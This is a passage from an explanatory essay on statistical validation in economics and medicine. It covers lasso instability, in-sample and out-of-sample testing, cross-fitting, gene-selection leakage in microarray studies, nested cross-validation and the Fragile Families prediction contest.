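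Each of the ten lasso models left more than half of the variables unused, but few variables were consistently used or unused across the groups. The R² stayed roughly constant.

Correlated predictors explain this. A home's number of rooms and its floor area carry much of the same information, so a model can use either. Suppose two predictors have a correlation of 0.95 and only one affects the price, adding a signal worth 0.5% of the noise variance. In a sample of 5,000 homes, the real predictor has an expected t-statistic of 5, which most researchers would consider conclusive, but the other one will look stronger in about one sample in five. Choosing the wrong one lowers R² by only about 0.05 percentage points, because it carries 90% of the signal. A hold-out of 41,808 homes is too small to detect that loss. If the signal were weaker, with an expected t-statistic of 2, the wrong predictor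 would look stronger in 38% of samples.

So a hold-out test can confirm that a model found some structure without showing which. Flexibility makes this worse, since the more functions a model can fit, the more likely it is that two very different ones predict equally well. Regularisation also distorts the coefficients. When the lasso drops floor area and keeps the number of rooms, the coefficient on rooms absorbs part of the effect of floor area. Economists call this omitted variable bias and usually worry about it for variables they could not measure, but here floor area is in the data and the lasso left it out.

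The lasso finds the right variables if, roughly, only a few variables matter and the others are at most weakly related to them. These are strong assumptions, and the ten regressions suggest that house data don't meet them. Macroeconomic data look similar. Chi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the lasso forecast about as well as ridge regression, but its choice of predictors was unstable.

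### The case for in-sample tests

Economists who study whether one variable predicts another often find a significant relationship in-sample but not out-of-sample. Inoue and Kilian's *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability* (2002) argues that in small, linear models this usually doesn't mean the in-sample result was spurious, although many take it as a sign that it was.

As Freedman's two regressions showed, the F-test accounts for irrelevant predictors in a model fixed in advance, but it is no longer valid after a search for the best predictors. Inoue and Kilian point out that an out-of-sample test fails in the same way if a researcher dislikes the result and tries another predictor. Splitting the data offers no protection unless something stops researchers from trying more models on the same test data. For either kind of test, the remedy is a higher threshold that accounts for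 the number of models tried.

With the thresholds corrected, both tests are equally reliable when there is no relationship to find. The in-sample test still has more power, the chance of detecting a relationship that exists, because it uses all the data. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and one predictor with an SNR of 0.01. The in-sample t-statistic averages 3.2 and exceeds 2 about 88% of the time. If half of the data is held out, we can favor the hold-out test by assuming that the other half gives the coefficient exactly. Even then, the t-statistic from comparing the model's squared errors with those of a zero forecast averages 1.1 and exceeds 2 only 19% of the time. The more sensitive covariance test, a relative of the forecast-encompassing tests that Inoue and Kilian examine, exceeds 2 about 59% of the time. Thresholds designed for these comparisons would reduce the in-sample test's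 advantage but not eliminate it.

Inoue and Kilian calculated the power of in-sample and out-of-sample tests for very large samples, with the first 30% to 70% of the data reserved for the initial fit. Without a search over predictors, the in-sample tests had more power in every case. After a search over two candidates, the one-sided in-sample test still always had the most power, but the ranking of the two-sided tests was less clear. They also argue that if a relationship held for only part of the period, a full-sample test will usually detect it and an out-of-sample test may not.

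The argument has limits, some of which they state. The results are approximations for large samples. They also concern whether a relationship exists, and a real one can still be too weak to improve forecasts. The most important limit for machine learning is that their correction for searching needs a list of the models the researcher could have tried. They say the correction is infeasible once the models can be nonlinear, because a given set of predictors then allows infinitely many. This problem applies to forests and neural networks.

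Researchers who build economic models to predict the effects of policies have a similar dispute. Some fit the model to one arm of a randomised trial and check its predictions on the other. Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013), in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, show that holding back data wastes information for an ideal Bayesian, who assigns probabilities to all the models and updates them on all the data. They then give a formal reason to hold data back anyway, which is that data mining can prevent this ideal analysis. In both disputes, the value of a hold-out depends on how much the researcher has searched among models and whether anyone else can see that search.

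Later tests are designed to handle many predictors while still using out-of-sample evidence. *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) computes an out-of-sample statistic for each candidate separately, then combines them into a single test of whether any of them predicts the outcome. The candidates can outnumber the observations.

### Predictability that nobody could have used

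For asset prices, one answer to Inoue and Kilian doesn't depend on researchers searching. In *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, Martin and Nagel (2022) accept that if a fixed process generates returns, in-sample and out-of-sample tests examine the same hypothesis and the in-sample test is more powerful. But investors also have to learn from data, and if they face hundreds of possible predictors, the two tests examine different hypotheses.

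In their model, each firm has a set of known characteristics, and its dividends grow according to

dividend growth = characteristics × coefficients + noise

Investors don't know the coefficients. They estimate them from past growth with the best possible method, which here is a form of ridge regression, and set prices accordingly. The return on a stock is then simply the investors' forecast error, and it has three parts:

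- Ridge shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so investors respond too little to the true effect of each characteristic.
- The past data contain noise, some of which gets into the estimated coefficients, so investors also respond to patterns that were never there.
- New, unpredictable noise arrives.

The first two parts depend on the firms' characteristics. An economist who later regresses the returns on those characteristics will find a real relationship in the data. But investors could not have acted on it, because the returns that reveal it had not yet occurred when they set the prices.

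This hardly matters with few characteristics but matters a lot with many. Consider an example with 1,000 firms, uncorrelated characteristics, four past periods of data, and dividend growth that is half signal and half noise. With five characteristics, the part of returns tied to them has a variance of about 0.1% of the noise variance, and a test at the 5% level that treats the noise variance as known would find predictability about 11% of the time. With 500 characteristics, that part's variance is 11% of the noise variance, and the same test would find predictability about 94% of the time. Investors' mistakes about each characteristic are equally small in both cases, but they add up across 500 characteristics.

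The predictability disappears out-of-sample. A trading strategy that uses coefficients estimated in one period earns nothing on average in the next, because investors have already used all the information in those coefficients. If investors shrink their estimates more than they should, some predictability remains out-of-sample, and this is the kind that needs to be explained by risk or human error.

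In 2020 slides on the same work, Martin and Nagel predicted monthly US stock returns from 1971 to 2018. They used 238 variables, which were each stock's monthly returns over most of the previous ten years and the squares of those returns. They ran ridge regressions on rolling 20-year windows, and the average in-sample R² was about three times the average out-of-sample R². According to the published article, the out-of-sample predictability was concentrated in the early decades and is close to zero in recent years. These results fit the model, but ordinary overfitting would also produce a gap between in-sample and out-of-sample R², since the economist's 238 coefficients fit some noise. The decline over time could also mean that investors used to neglect the information in past prices and no longer do.

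Martin and Nagel's argument is specific to markets, where the outcome depends on other people's predictions. It doesn't extend to house features such as the number of bathrooms, which don't reflect anyone's forecast errors. But it gives economists who study returns a reason to want out-of-sample tests even when nobody has searched the data for predictors.

### Cross-fitting: held-out data in the service of a coefficient

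Economists had already encountered overfitting in their own methods. To estimate the effect of schooling on wages, some use distance to the nearest college as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects schooling and, they assume, has no other connection with wages. They first predict schooling from the instrument, then regress wages on the predicted schooling. This is meant to discard the part of schooling that reflects things like ambition, which also raise wages directly.

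The first step of instrumental-variables estimation is a prediction problem, and fitting it in-sample keeps some of the confounded variation in schooling that it is meant to remove. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 people and turns distance into 30 instruments, using different cut-offs and interactions with demographic variables, with a combined SNR of 0.03. The 30 coefficients fit 30/1,000, or 0.03, of the noise variance, which is as large as the signal. Half of the variation in predicted schooling is then noise, so the estimated effect is about halfway between the true effect and the biased least-squares estimate. In 1995, Angrist and Krueger proposed fitting the first step on one half of the sample and using it to predict schooling in the other half.

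Double machine learning, which Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues published in 2018, applies the same idea to flexible models. Suppose the question is how much a fireplace adds to a home's value, given everything else in the survey:

log value = θ × fireplace + g(other variables) + noise

The function g can take any shape, and only θ, the effect of the fireplace, is of interest. The procedure with five folds is:

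1. Split the homes at random into five folds and set one aside.
2. On the other four, fit one flexible model that predicts log value from the other variables, and a second that predicts whether the home has a fireplace from the same variables.
3. In the fold set aside, subtract both predictions from the actual figures. This leaves the part of each home's value, and the part of its having a fireplace, that the other variables don't predict.
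4. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, so that every home has two residuals from models that never saw it.
5. Regress the value residuals on the fireplace residuals across all the homes. The slope is the estimate of θ, and it comes with an ordinary standard error.

Rotating the folds, called cross-fitting, uses every home for both purposes. The final regression therefore loses no data, which addresses much of Inoue and Kilian's complaint about splitting the sample.

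In the house data, the forest's in-sample residuals are only about half as large as they should be, because each home's own price gets nearly half the weight in its fitted value. If we used those residuals to estimate the effect of a fireplace, and the model for fireplaces barely overfitted, as a lasso might, the estimate would also be about half the true effect. The forest's hold-out R² would not reveal this problem, since the forest predicts new homes well.

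The second model reduces the bias that regularisation can cause. A lasso that predicts value might drop floor area in favour of the number of rooms. If large homes tend to have fireplaces, the estimated effect of a fireplace then includes some of the effect of floor area. With two models, the bias is roughly the product of their errors, so such a mistake is serious only if both models make it. With 10,000 homes, the standard error of the estimate is on the order of 1/√10,000, or 0.01 in standardised units. Two models that are each off by 0.1 would contribute a bias of up to about 0.01, so their errors need to be somewhat smaller than 0.1, which is far easier to achieve than the 0.01 a single model would need.

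Even with cross-fitting, θ can't be observed, so the held-out folds can only test how well the two models predict. If fireplaces are more common in well-kept homes and the survey doesn't record upkeep, the estimate of θ will be too high however good those predictions are.

The split also makes the results unstable, because a new shuffle gives different models and a different estimate. With weak signals or few observations, this can move a p-value across the significance threshold. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with many shuffles and report the median or average. Recent work studies how many repetitions are needed for someone else with the same data to reach the same conclusion. This instability also affects simple tests of predictive accuracy, such as whether household surveys can predict who will be poor 13 years later.

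Choices made before any fitting also matter. Economists often give a lasso the squares and products of their control variables, and must first decide whether to centre each variable on its mean, on its median or not at all. This decision doesn't change a least-squares fit if the simpler terms are included too. But the lasso's penalty depends on how the variables are coded, and in practice this choice alone has moved estimated effects by up to two standard errors. The published standard error doesn't include that variation, and cross-fitting can't reveal it because every fold uses the same coding.

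## Cancer diagnosis from gene expression: how a validation can itself be contaminated

Cross-fitting works because each home's residual comes from a model trained without that home. Around 2000, many cancer researchers believed that cross-validation protected their results in the same way, but they had let the test patients influence the model before cross-validation began. After such leakage, the test no longer measures performance on new cases.

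The data came from microarrays, chips that measure how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. Researchers used these measurements to train classifiers, models that predict a category such as tumour or normal tissue. A study typically had between 10 and 100 samples and thousands of genes, so some genes were bound to separate the categories by chance. Simon (2003), in *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, warned that without suitable statistics such data can be "a veritable fountain of false findings".

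The usual score for a classifier is its error rate, the share of samples it misclassifies. The baseline forecast is always the more common class.

### The same data with two error rates

Several teams had reported classifiers that used only two or three genes and made almost no mistakes. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two of the datasets behind these claims. One measured 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. The other measured 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples, 47 of one type and 25 of another. In both, always guessing the more common class gives an error rate of about 35%.

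The published studies had chosen their genes using all the samples, then cross-validated a classifier built on those genes. Ambroise and McLachlan instead chose the genes again in each fold, using only that fold's training samples. The classifier in this comparison is Fisher's linear discriminant, a weighted sum of gene measurements, with genes added one at a time.

| Dataset | Genes chosen once, on all samples | Genes chosen anew in each fold |
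|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5%, with three genes | about 15%, with eight or so genes |
| Leukaemia | 0%, with three genes | about 5% |

In the colon data, this is the difference between four mistakes and about nine. The figures in the second column are probably still a little too low, because Ambroise and McLachlan first used all the samples to cut each dataset to 400 genes and save computing time. This is a small leak of the same kind, which they acknowledge but ignore.

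They also checked the colon result on held-out tissue. They split the 62 samples into random halves, chose genes and trained a support vector machine on one half, and tested it on the other. (A support vector machine draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes.) Over 50 splits, the average test error was at least 17.5%, however many genes they used. Ten-fold cross-validation came close to the test error when it included the choice of genes. Discarding genes didn't make the classifier more accurate. The error stayed flat until about 64 genes were left, then rose.

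So the colon genes do carry a real signal, but leakage made a decent classifier look nearly perfect. Part of the reason may be six colon samples whose labels other researchers had questioned. When Ambroise and McLachlan removed them, the gap between the two error rates almost vanished. A model that predicts a wrong label has fitted a mistake, and genes that match the mistake are much easier to find when the gene search includes that sample. Ambroise and McLachlan caution, though, that any classifier looks good once the difficult cases are removed.

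### Where the labels get in

To isolate the effect of leakage, Ambroise and McLachlan randomly shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that no gene could predict them. When they chose genes using all the samples, cross-validation gave an average error of about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. The error was between 40% and 45% when they chose genes using only the training samples in each fold. This is close to the 46% error expected on shuffled labels from a classifier that predicts "tumour" as often as tumours occur.

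Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003), in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, simulated datasets of pure noise. Each had 20 imaginary patients with 6,000 random gene measurements apiece, ten labelled as one class and ten as the other. Any classifier should get about ten of the 20 wrong. When they tested a classifier on the same patients they had used to train it, it made no mistakes in 98.2% of the datasets. When they chose the genes using all 20 patients and then cross-validated the classifier, it still made no mistakes in 90.2% of them. When they chose the genes again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training patients, the median was 11 mistakes.

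A simple version of the faulty procedure, keeping ten genes, goes like this:

1. For each of the 6,000 genes, compute the average in class A and the average in class B. Keep the ten genes with the largest differences.
2. Set patient 1 aside.
3. Compute the two class averages of the ten genes from the other 19 patients.
4. Assign patient 1 to the class with the closer averages.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 for every other patient and count the mistakes.

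Patient 1's label influences the model at step 1, when the genes are chosen. The later steps are a correct leave-one-out cross-validation, so the error is easy to miss in a published description. The fix is to set each of the 20 patients aside in turn and choose the genes again each time, using only the other 19.

One label in 20 matters this much because it helps determine which genes are chosen. Among 6,000 useless genes, the ten with the largest differences between the classes will differ by about 3.4 standard errors on average, or 1.5 standard deviations of a gene's activity. Patient 1 contributed to those differences, so the patient's value on each chosen gene is shifted towards the patient's own class by an average of half the difference, or 0.76 standard deviations. Over ten genes the shifts add up to 7.6, while the random variation adds up to only about 3.2. The classifier will therefore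 misclassify patient 1 less than 1% of the time, and will get all 20 patients right in roughly 85% of datasets. If the genes are chosen without patient 1, the expected shift is zero and the prediction is right only half the time.

The same reasoning gives a rough rule for any such study. With n patients in two classes of similar size, and k chosen genes whose average difference is t standard errors,

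lean / random variation ≈ t × √(k / n)

and the reported error is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below minus this number. For 62 patients and the best eight of 2,000 useless genes, the rule predicts an error of about 13%, and for the best 128 an error below 0.1%. Ambroise and McLachlan's shuffled data gave about 10% and close to zero, even though real genes are correlated and their procedure chose genes in a different way.

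Adding patients reduces the bias from the leak only slowly. With 1,000 patients and the best ten of 6,000 useless genes, the faulty procedure would still give an estimated error of 37%, when the true error is 50%. Many properly validated results in medicine have an error of 37% or more.

Some steps before the split don't do this damage. For example, a researcher can keep the 1,000 genes that vary most across all the patients, because that choice doesn't use the labels.

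Correct cross-validation still works with thousands of genes, though some scientists have worried that it must fail. They reason that one gene out of thousands will split all the patients almost perfectly, and so will also split any fold of them. It will, but correct cross-validation chooses a gene without the held-out patients, so it uses this one only if it also looks best on the remaining patients. If the data are noise, a gene's success with 16 patients doesn't help predict the other four.

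This mistake has affected the results that doctors read. One breast cancer study used gene activity to predict which patients would develop metastases within five years. Of the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the classifier misclassified 12 (27%) under improper cross-validation and 18 (41%) under proper cross-validation. Simon notes that the researchers computed both figures but reported the proper one only in a supplement on their website.

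### Choosing the settings on the same folds

Even when a researcher selects the genes correctly inside every fold, the reported error can be too low if it is the lowest cross-validated error among many candidate settings. Mullainathan and Spiess avoided this bias in the house-price data by keeping a separate hold-out set.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the bias that comes from tuning a classifier and reporting its lowest cross-validated error. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 patients, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random genes. Because the genes were random, the true error was 50%. They first tuned a shrunken centroids classifier, which compares a patient with the average profile of each class. Its one setting controls how far the two profiles are pulled together. The lowest cross-validated error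 averaged 37.8%. They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine that used three genes, correctly selected inside each fold, and the average was 41.7%. For each classifier, the reported error was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

A small search can produce a bias of this size. Even if the 40 predictions were independent, the error rate would have a standard error of about eight points, so the best of about ten unrelated tries would give a bias of 12 points. Similar settings produce similar classifiers, so a grid of hundreds of settings may amount to only a few unrelated tries.

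Varma and Simon's remedy is nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the settings and an outer loop measures the result:

1. Divide the patients into ten outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining patients into ten inner folds. For each candidate setting, predict each inner fold with a classifier whose genes and weights come only from the other nine, and average the errors.
3. Take the setting with the lowest average error. Choose the genes again and refit, using all the patients outside the outer fold.
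4. Predict the patients in the outer fold and record the mistakes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds, starting afresh each time. The average of the recorded mistakes is the reported error.
6. To get the model for actual use, run steps 2 and 3 once on all the patients.

The ten outer rounds may produce ten different settings and ten different lists of genes. This is fine, because the score measures the whole procedure for building a classifier, not any one classifier built that way. Nested cross-validation takes more computing time. With 20 candidate settings, it requires 2,010 fits, counting the refit in each outer round, while ordinary cross-validation requires 200.

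On pure noise, nested cross-validation gave the shrunken centroids an average error of 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. When Varma and Simon gave ten of the 6,000 genes a real difference between the classes, the support vector machine had a true error of 32.0% and a nested estimate of 35.3%. They attributed both gaps to training on 39 patients instead of 40. That can explain the second gap but hardly the first, because more data does not help predict noise. A more likely cause of the first is that removing one patient leaves 19 in that patient's class and 20 in the other, so a classifier that favours the larger class will be biased towards the wrong class.

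The distinction between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess that choice predates microarrays. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) traces it to the statistician Mervyn Stone and notes that researchers still tended to report the winning model's own cross-validation error. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019) confirmed the difference on random data. Nested cross-validation and a plain split into training and test data both gave chance-level performance estimates at every sample size, and only the methods that pooled training and test data gave overly optimistic ones.

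Training a neural network adds a less visible kind of tuning, because a typical run checks the validation score at regular intervals and keeps the version with the best one. Twenty runs with 50 checks each use the same validation data 1,000 times. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, show that the best validation loss can be too low by up to √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.7, standard errors on average. The same formula gave the largest t-statistic in a search over useless predictors, and again it is an upper limit, because successive versions of one network are much alike.

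Nested cross-validation removes the bias that tuning adds to the score, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen settings are good. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that when choosing settings, low random variation in the validation score is at least as important as low bias. If the score is noisy, the search fits the noise and picks a worse model. Suppose two settings have true error rates of 20% and 25%, and a researcher compares them on 60 patients. If their errors are independent, the worse setting will look better about a quarter of the time. Cawley and Talbot found that the loss from this overfitting is often as large as the difference in performance between learning algorithms. So when a study finds one algorithm better than another, the difference may be due only to luckier tuning.

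### What a score from 60 patients is worth

Even without a leak, a cross-validated error rate from a small study is imprecise. For 62 patients and an error rate of 15%, the simple formula for a proportion gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 24%. Ambroise and McLachlan found the support vector machine two or three points better than Fisher's discriminant, a difference of one or two patients in each dataset. Narrowing the interval to three points either side would take about 540 patients.

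That formula assumes independent mistakes, but mistakes in cross-validation are not independent. In the noise simulation by Simon, Radmacher and colleagues, the number of mistakes among 20 patients ranged from 0 to 20 across the simulated datasets, even with the genes chosen correctly. Twenty fair coins would all land the same way only about twice in a million attempts. Leave-one-out predictions are more likely to be all right or all wrong because any two of the 20 training sets share 18 patients, which makes the classifiers similar. A perfect score from a small study can therefore come from noise even when the researchers did everything right.

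Partly for this reason, Ambroise and McLachlan prefer ten-fold to leave-one-out cross-validation. Ten-fold estimates are slightly more biased, because each classifier trains on fewer patients, but they vary less. The two also recommend a version of the bootstrap that trains classifiers on random resamples of the patients and tests each one on the roughly 37% of patients its resample misses. It then combines this test error with the training error, which gets less weight the more the model overfits. In their data, this method was slightly more accurate overall than ten-fold cross-validation.

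Researchers often report the spread of scores across folds as if it were the uncertainty of the average. Gaël Varoquaux, who works on brain imaging, argued in *Cross-validation failure* (2018) that this badly understates the uncertainty. He put the true error bars at around ten percentage points either side for 100 people, a common sample size in his field. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani found a similar problem with the standard confidence interval in *Cross-validation* (2023). Each case is used for training in some folds and testing in another, so the errors are correlated, and a formula that ignores this gives intervals that are too narrow, sometimes far too narrow. The paper uses a form of nested cross-validation to estimate the missing variance. It also shows that, for least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other datasets of the same kind, rather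 than the error of the model in hand.

*Estimating misclassification error* (2012) advises repeating cross-validation 10 to 30 times with different random folds when there are more predictors than cases. This reduces the variation in the error estimate that comes from how the patients are divided into folds, but not the variation that comes from which 62 patients were sampled.

*A Case Study*, an example from an online textbook, describes a researcher with 75 samples in each of two classes and about 10,000 predictors, who wanted an accuracy of at least 80%. After a broad search over the settings of two methods, the best cross-validated accuracy was just under 60%. A search like that could reach nearly 60% with no signal at all, because with 105 training samples, a useless classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about five points around 50%. Researchers are probably most tempted to pick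 out the best-looking genes first and then try again when they have a disappointing result like this and a target to meet.

### Deciding what has to be new

In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial from October 2026, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer start by asking what will be new when someone uses the model. If a hospital wants to diagnose new patients, the test set must contain only patients who have no data in the training set. Suppose a dataset has 600 short recordings of brain activity from 30 people. A random split puts recordings from the same person in both the training and test sets, so a flexible model can learn to recognise the person, whose diagnosis it saw in training. For a claim about new people, the sample size is the number of people, 30.

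Repeating this kind of faulty split many times gives very stable scores, which can mislead readers who take stability as a sign of reliability. Baygin and colleagues consider it not enough to report that a study "used 10-fold cross-validation". A reader needs to know what the folds divided and which steps of the analysis happened inside them. They recommend nested cross-validation when the data influence any choice in building the model. It is unnecessary if researchers fix the model completely in advance and have a large untouched test set.

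In one early lymphoma study, according to Simon, the researchers tried several kinds of model on two-thirds of their samples and settled every detail of one before looking at the remaining third. They changed nothing afterwards.

### Validation on an independent study

Splitting a dataset, however carefully, tests a model only on patients from the same study. They came through the same clinics under the same entry rules, and the same laboratory processed their samples. Simon points out that a cross-validated error applies to future patients only if genes and disease are related in the same way in them as in the study's patients. In 2003, most microarray studies had not checked whether another laboratory would get the same measurements.

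A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that part of what the predictors say about the outcome holds everywhere, with variance G, and part holds only within one study, with variance S. A model that learned its own study perfectly would, on a new patient from that study, remove G + S from the squared error of the baseline forecast, which is the average outcome. In another study it still gains from the general part, but it applies the first study's peculiarities where they don't belong. The gain becomes

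(G + S) − 2S = G − S

which is negative if the peculiarities outweigh the general part. No split within the first study can detect this, because its peculiarities are present in the training and the test patients alike.

Chekroud and colleagues ran the corresponding test in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024). With data from five clinical trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia, they trained models to predict which patients would improve. The models predicted well within the trial they were trained on but no better than chance on the other trials.

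Training on four trials together and predicting the fifth did not help either, although under the simple model it should have. Pooling four trials averages out most of their peculiarities, so the gain on the fifth would be G − S/4. The failure of the pooled models suggests that the general part was very small, although estimation error may also have hidden it. Holding out a whole trial is the right kind of test for a model meant for new settings, but with five trials it gives only five results to average, however many patients each trial enrolled.

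An independent study also catches leaks that nobody noticed, since its patients can't have influenced the choice of genes or settings.

### How common leakage is

In 2003, Simon complained that biologists and methodologists had published many invalid claims in the most prominent journals, all based on improper cross-validation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later collected published reviews that had found leakage in research using machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023) lists 294 affected papers in 17 fields, from medicine to political science. By May 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

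These figures don't give a rate, because they include only papers that someone re-examined and leave out fields where nobody has looked. Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked a set of studies that predict civil wars, in which complex machine-learning models had appeared to do much better than logistic regression, a standard method that is decades old. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

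## Children's life outcomes: many research teams and one sealed test set

In the cancer studies, the people who built a classifier also held the diagnoses of the patients they tested it on, so the diagnoses could leak into the model. In a prediction contest, the organiser withholds the test outcomes from the teams, who all predict the same cases from the same data and are scored on the same error measure. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one such contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, which measured how well the teams could predict the course of a family's life.

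The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which follows several thousand children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the parents at the child's birth and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. At some ages they also questioned teachers and the child, gave vocabulary tests and observed the home. By 2017 they had collected the age-15 data but not released them, so outsiders could try to predict outcomes that none of them had seen.

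The organisers chose six of these outcomes. Two concerned the child: grade point average (GPA), from self-reported grades in four subjects, and grit, or perseverance. The other four were the household's material hardship (such as unpaid bills or missed meals), eviction, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether that caregiver had taken job training.

### A public leaderboard and a sealed hold-out

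The contest went like this:

1. Every team received the same background file, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. About 73% of the entries were blank, often because a question didn't apply or a family had missed an interview.
2. The organisers sorted the families by city, parents' relationship, mother's race and the outcomes themselves, then cut the sorted list into groups of eight. In each group they randomly assigned four families to the training set, one to the leaderboard set and three to the hold-out.
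3. Teams received the age-15 outcomes of the training families only.
4. From March to August 2017, teams could upload predictions for all the families, along with their code and a written explanation. The website showed each submission's mean squared error on the leaderboard families, ranked against everyone else's.
5. After the deadline, the organisers scored the submissions on the hold-out. Until then, neither they nor the teams knew how any submission had done on it.

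The leaderboard needed its own families because every upload reveals a little about the hidden outcomes. The error that a team sees is

mean squared error = mean of y² − 2 × mean of (y × prediction) + mean of prediction²

A team can compute the last term from its own predictions and learn the first by uploading a column of zeros. From each further upload, the team learns how a column of its choosing covaries with the hidden outcomes, which is the only information about the outcomes that least squares requires. After uploading 100 columns of random numbers, a team could regress the outcomes of the 530 leaderboard families on them. As in Freedman's table, noise alone would give an R² of about 100/529, or 0.19, the same as the best genuine score for GPA in the contest.

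Few teams would cheat so openly, but a team that tries many small changes and keeps the ones that raise its leaderboard score is also fitting the leaderboard, perhaps without noticing. Neither approach improves predictions for the sealed families. Many leaderboard families had missing outcomes (226 of the 530 had no GPA on record), and the organisers filled these gaps with random draws from the known values to help detect such overfitting. A model built without leaderboard feedback cannot predict random draws, so a team that appeared to do so must have been fitting the leaderboard.

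The hold-out also revealed ordinary overfitting. Some submissions had an R² near 1 on the training families but close to 0 on the hold-out, and training scores predicted hold-out scores only modestly.

One selection effect remained, since the organisers used the hold-out both to pick the best of 160 submissions and to report its score. Salganik and colleagues consider the resulting bias small, and a rough calculation supports this for most outcomes. Suppose the submissions were one shared forecast plus 160 unrelated, useless variations on it. Picking the submission that scored best would raise R² above the shared forecast's by at most about 2 ln(160) / 1,000, or 0.01, on a hold-out of 1,000 families. That is negligible next to a score of 0.19, but not next to 0.03. The number of submissions is public, and Inoue and Kilian's correction for searching requires that number.

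### What 160 teams achieved

*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best hold-out R² for each outcome. The baseline is the average outcome among the training families. The family counts include only families with a known outcome.

| Outcome at age 15 | Training families | Hold-out families | Best hold-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 1,459 | 1,099 | 0.23 |
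| GPA | 1,165 | 886 | 0.19 |
| Grit | 1,418 | 1,075 | 0.06 |
| Eviction | 1,459 | 1,103 | 0.05 |
| Job training | 1,461 | 1,104 | 0.05 |
| Layoff | 1,277 | 994 | 0.03 |

Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019) built the winning models for GPA, grit and layoff. In *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, they describe the models as at most 20% better than predicting the training average.

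A model with a low R² on a rare event can be more useful than its score suggests. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that 6% of the training families had experienced an eviction, compared with 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training, which makes the R² scores for the three outcomes hard to compare. For eviction, a model could reach an R² of 0.05 by identifying a tenth of the families as having a 22% risk and giving the rest a risk of about 4%. Most of the families it flagged would not be evicted, but an agency with limited money for rent support might still find the list useful.

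The average is also an easy baseline to beat. The organisers therefore added a stricter one, a regression on four predictors chosen by an expert in the field. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the same outcome at age nine, or the closest available measure. This benchmark was only slightly worse than the best submission for each outcome, and it beat many of the others.

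Overfitting explains much of that. Estimating ten or so coefficients (some of the predictors are categories) from 1,165 children adds about 1% of the noise variance to the error of a GPA forecast. Least squares on 500 predictors would add about 75%, so the predictors would have to explain more than 40% of the variation in grades for the regression to beat the average. Regularised methods lose less, but they still have to use the training data to find out which of the 12,942 variables matter, which the expert already knew. A team that compared its model only with the average would have credited the algorithm with accuracy that four well-chosen variables could provide.

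The teams used very different techniques but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because well-calibrated forecasts with a low R² vary little. If the R² is 0.19, a forecast's average squared distance from the truth is 0.81 times the outcome's variance, but the distance between two uncorrelated forecasts would be only 0.38 times that variance.

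The organisers' attempts to combine the submissions provide better evidence. Averaging two unrelated forecasts that each had an R² of 0.19 would give an R² of about 0.29, but combining the real ones barely improved accuracy, so the teams had mostly found the same signal.

### Little signal, missing variables or too few families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts:

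expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the noise, here the variation in outcomes among people who are identical on every predictor, and learning error is the sum of bias² and variance. The noise is irreducible only for a given list of predictors, and a longer list might lower it. Asking for "more data" can therefore mean quite different things:

| Change | Irreducible error | Learning error |
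|---|---|---|
| More families | Same | Falls |
| More variables | Falls if they are relevant | May rise |
| More of both | Falls if the variables are relevant | Depends on whether the number of families keeps up |

To find out what the predictors had missed, the team interviewed 73 people in 40 families from the study. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning GPA model's prediction. None of the children came from the training set. The lead interviewer did not know the child's predicted or actual GPA.

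Some causes arose after age nine, too late for any predictor to record them. Bella's predicted GPA was 3.06, but her actual GPA was 1.50 after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Charles attended an online school and spent the term used to measure his GPA working in the basement, where he often played video games. He reported a GPA of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and his grades recovered once his mother moved him back upstairs. His case also shows that one term's grades are a noisy measure of how a child does at school.

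In other families, the cause existed before age nine, but the survey missed it or recorded it crudely. Lola's GPA was 3.75 against a predicted 3.04, and an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school on the mornings when her mother could not. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25 against a predicted 2.71. She had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

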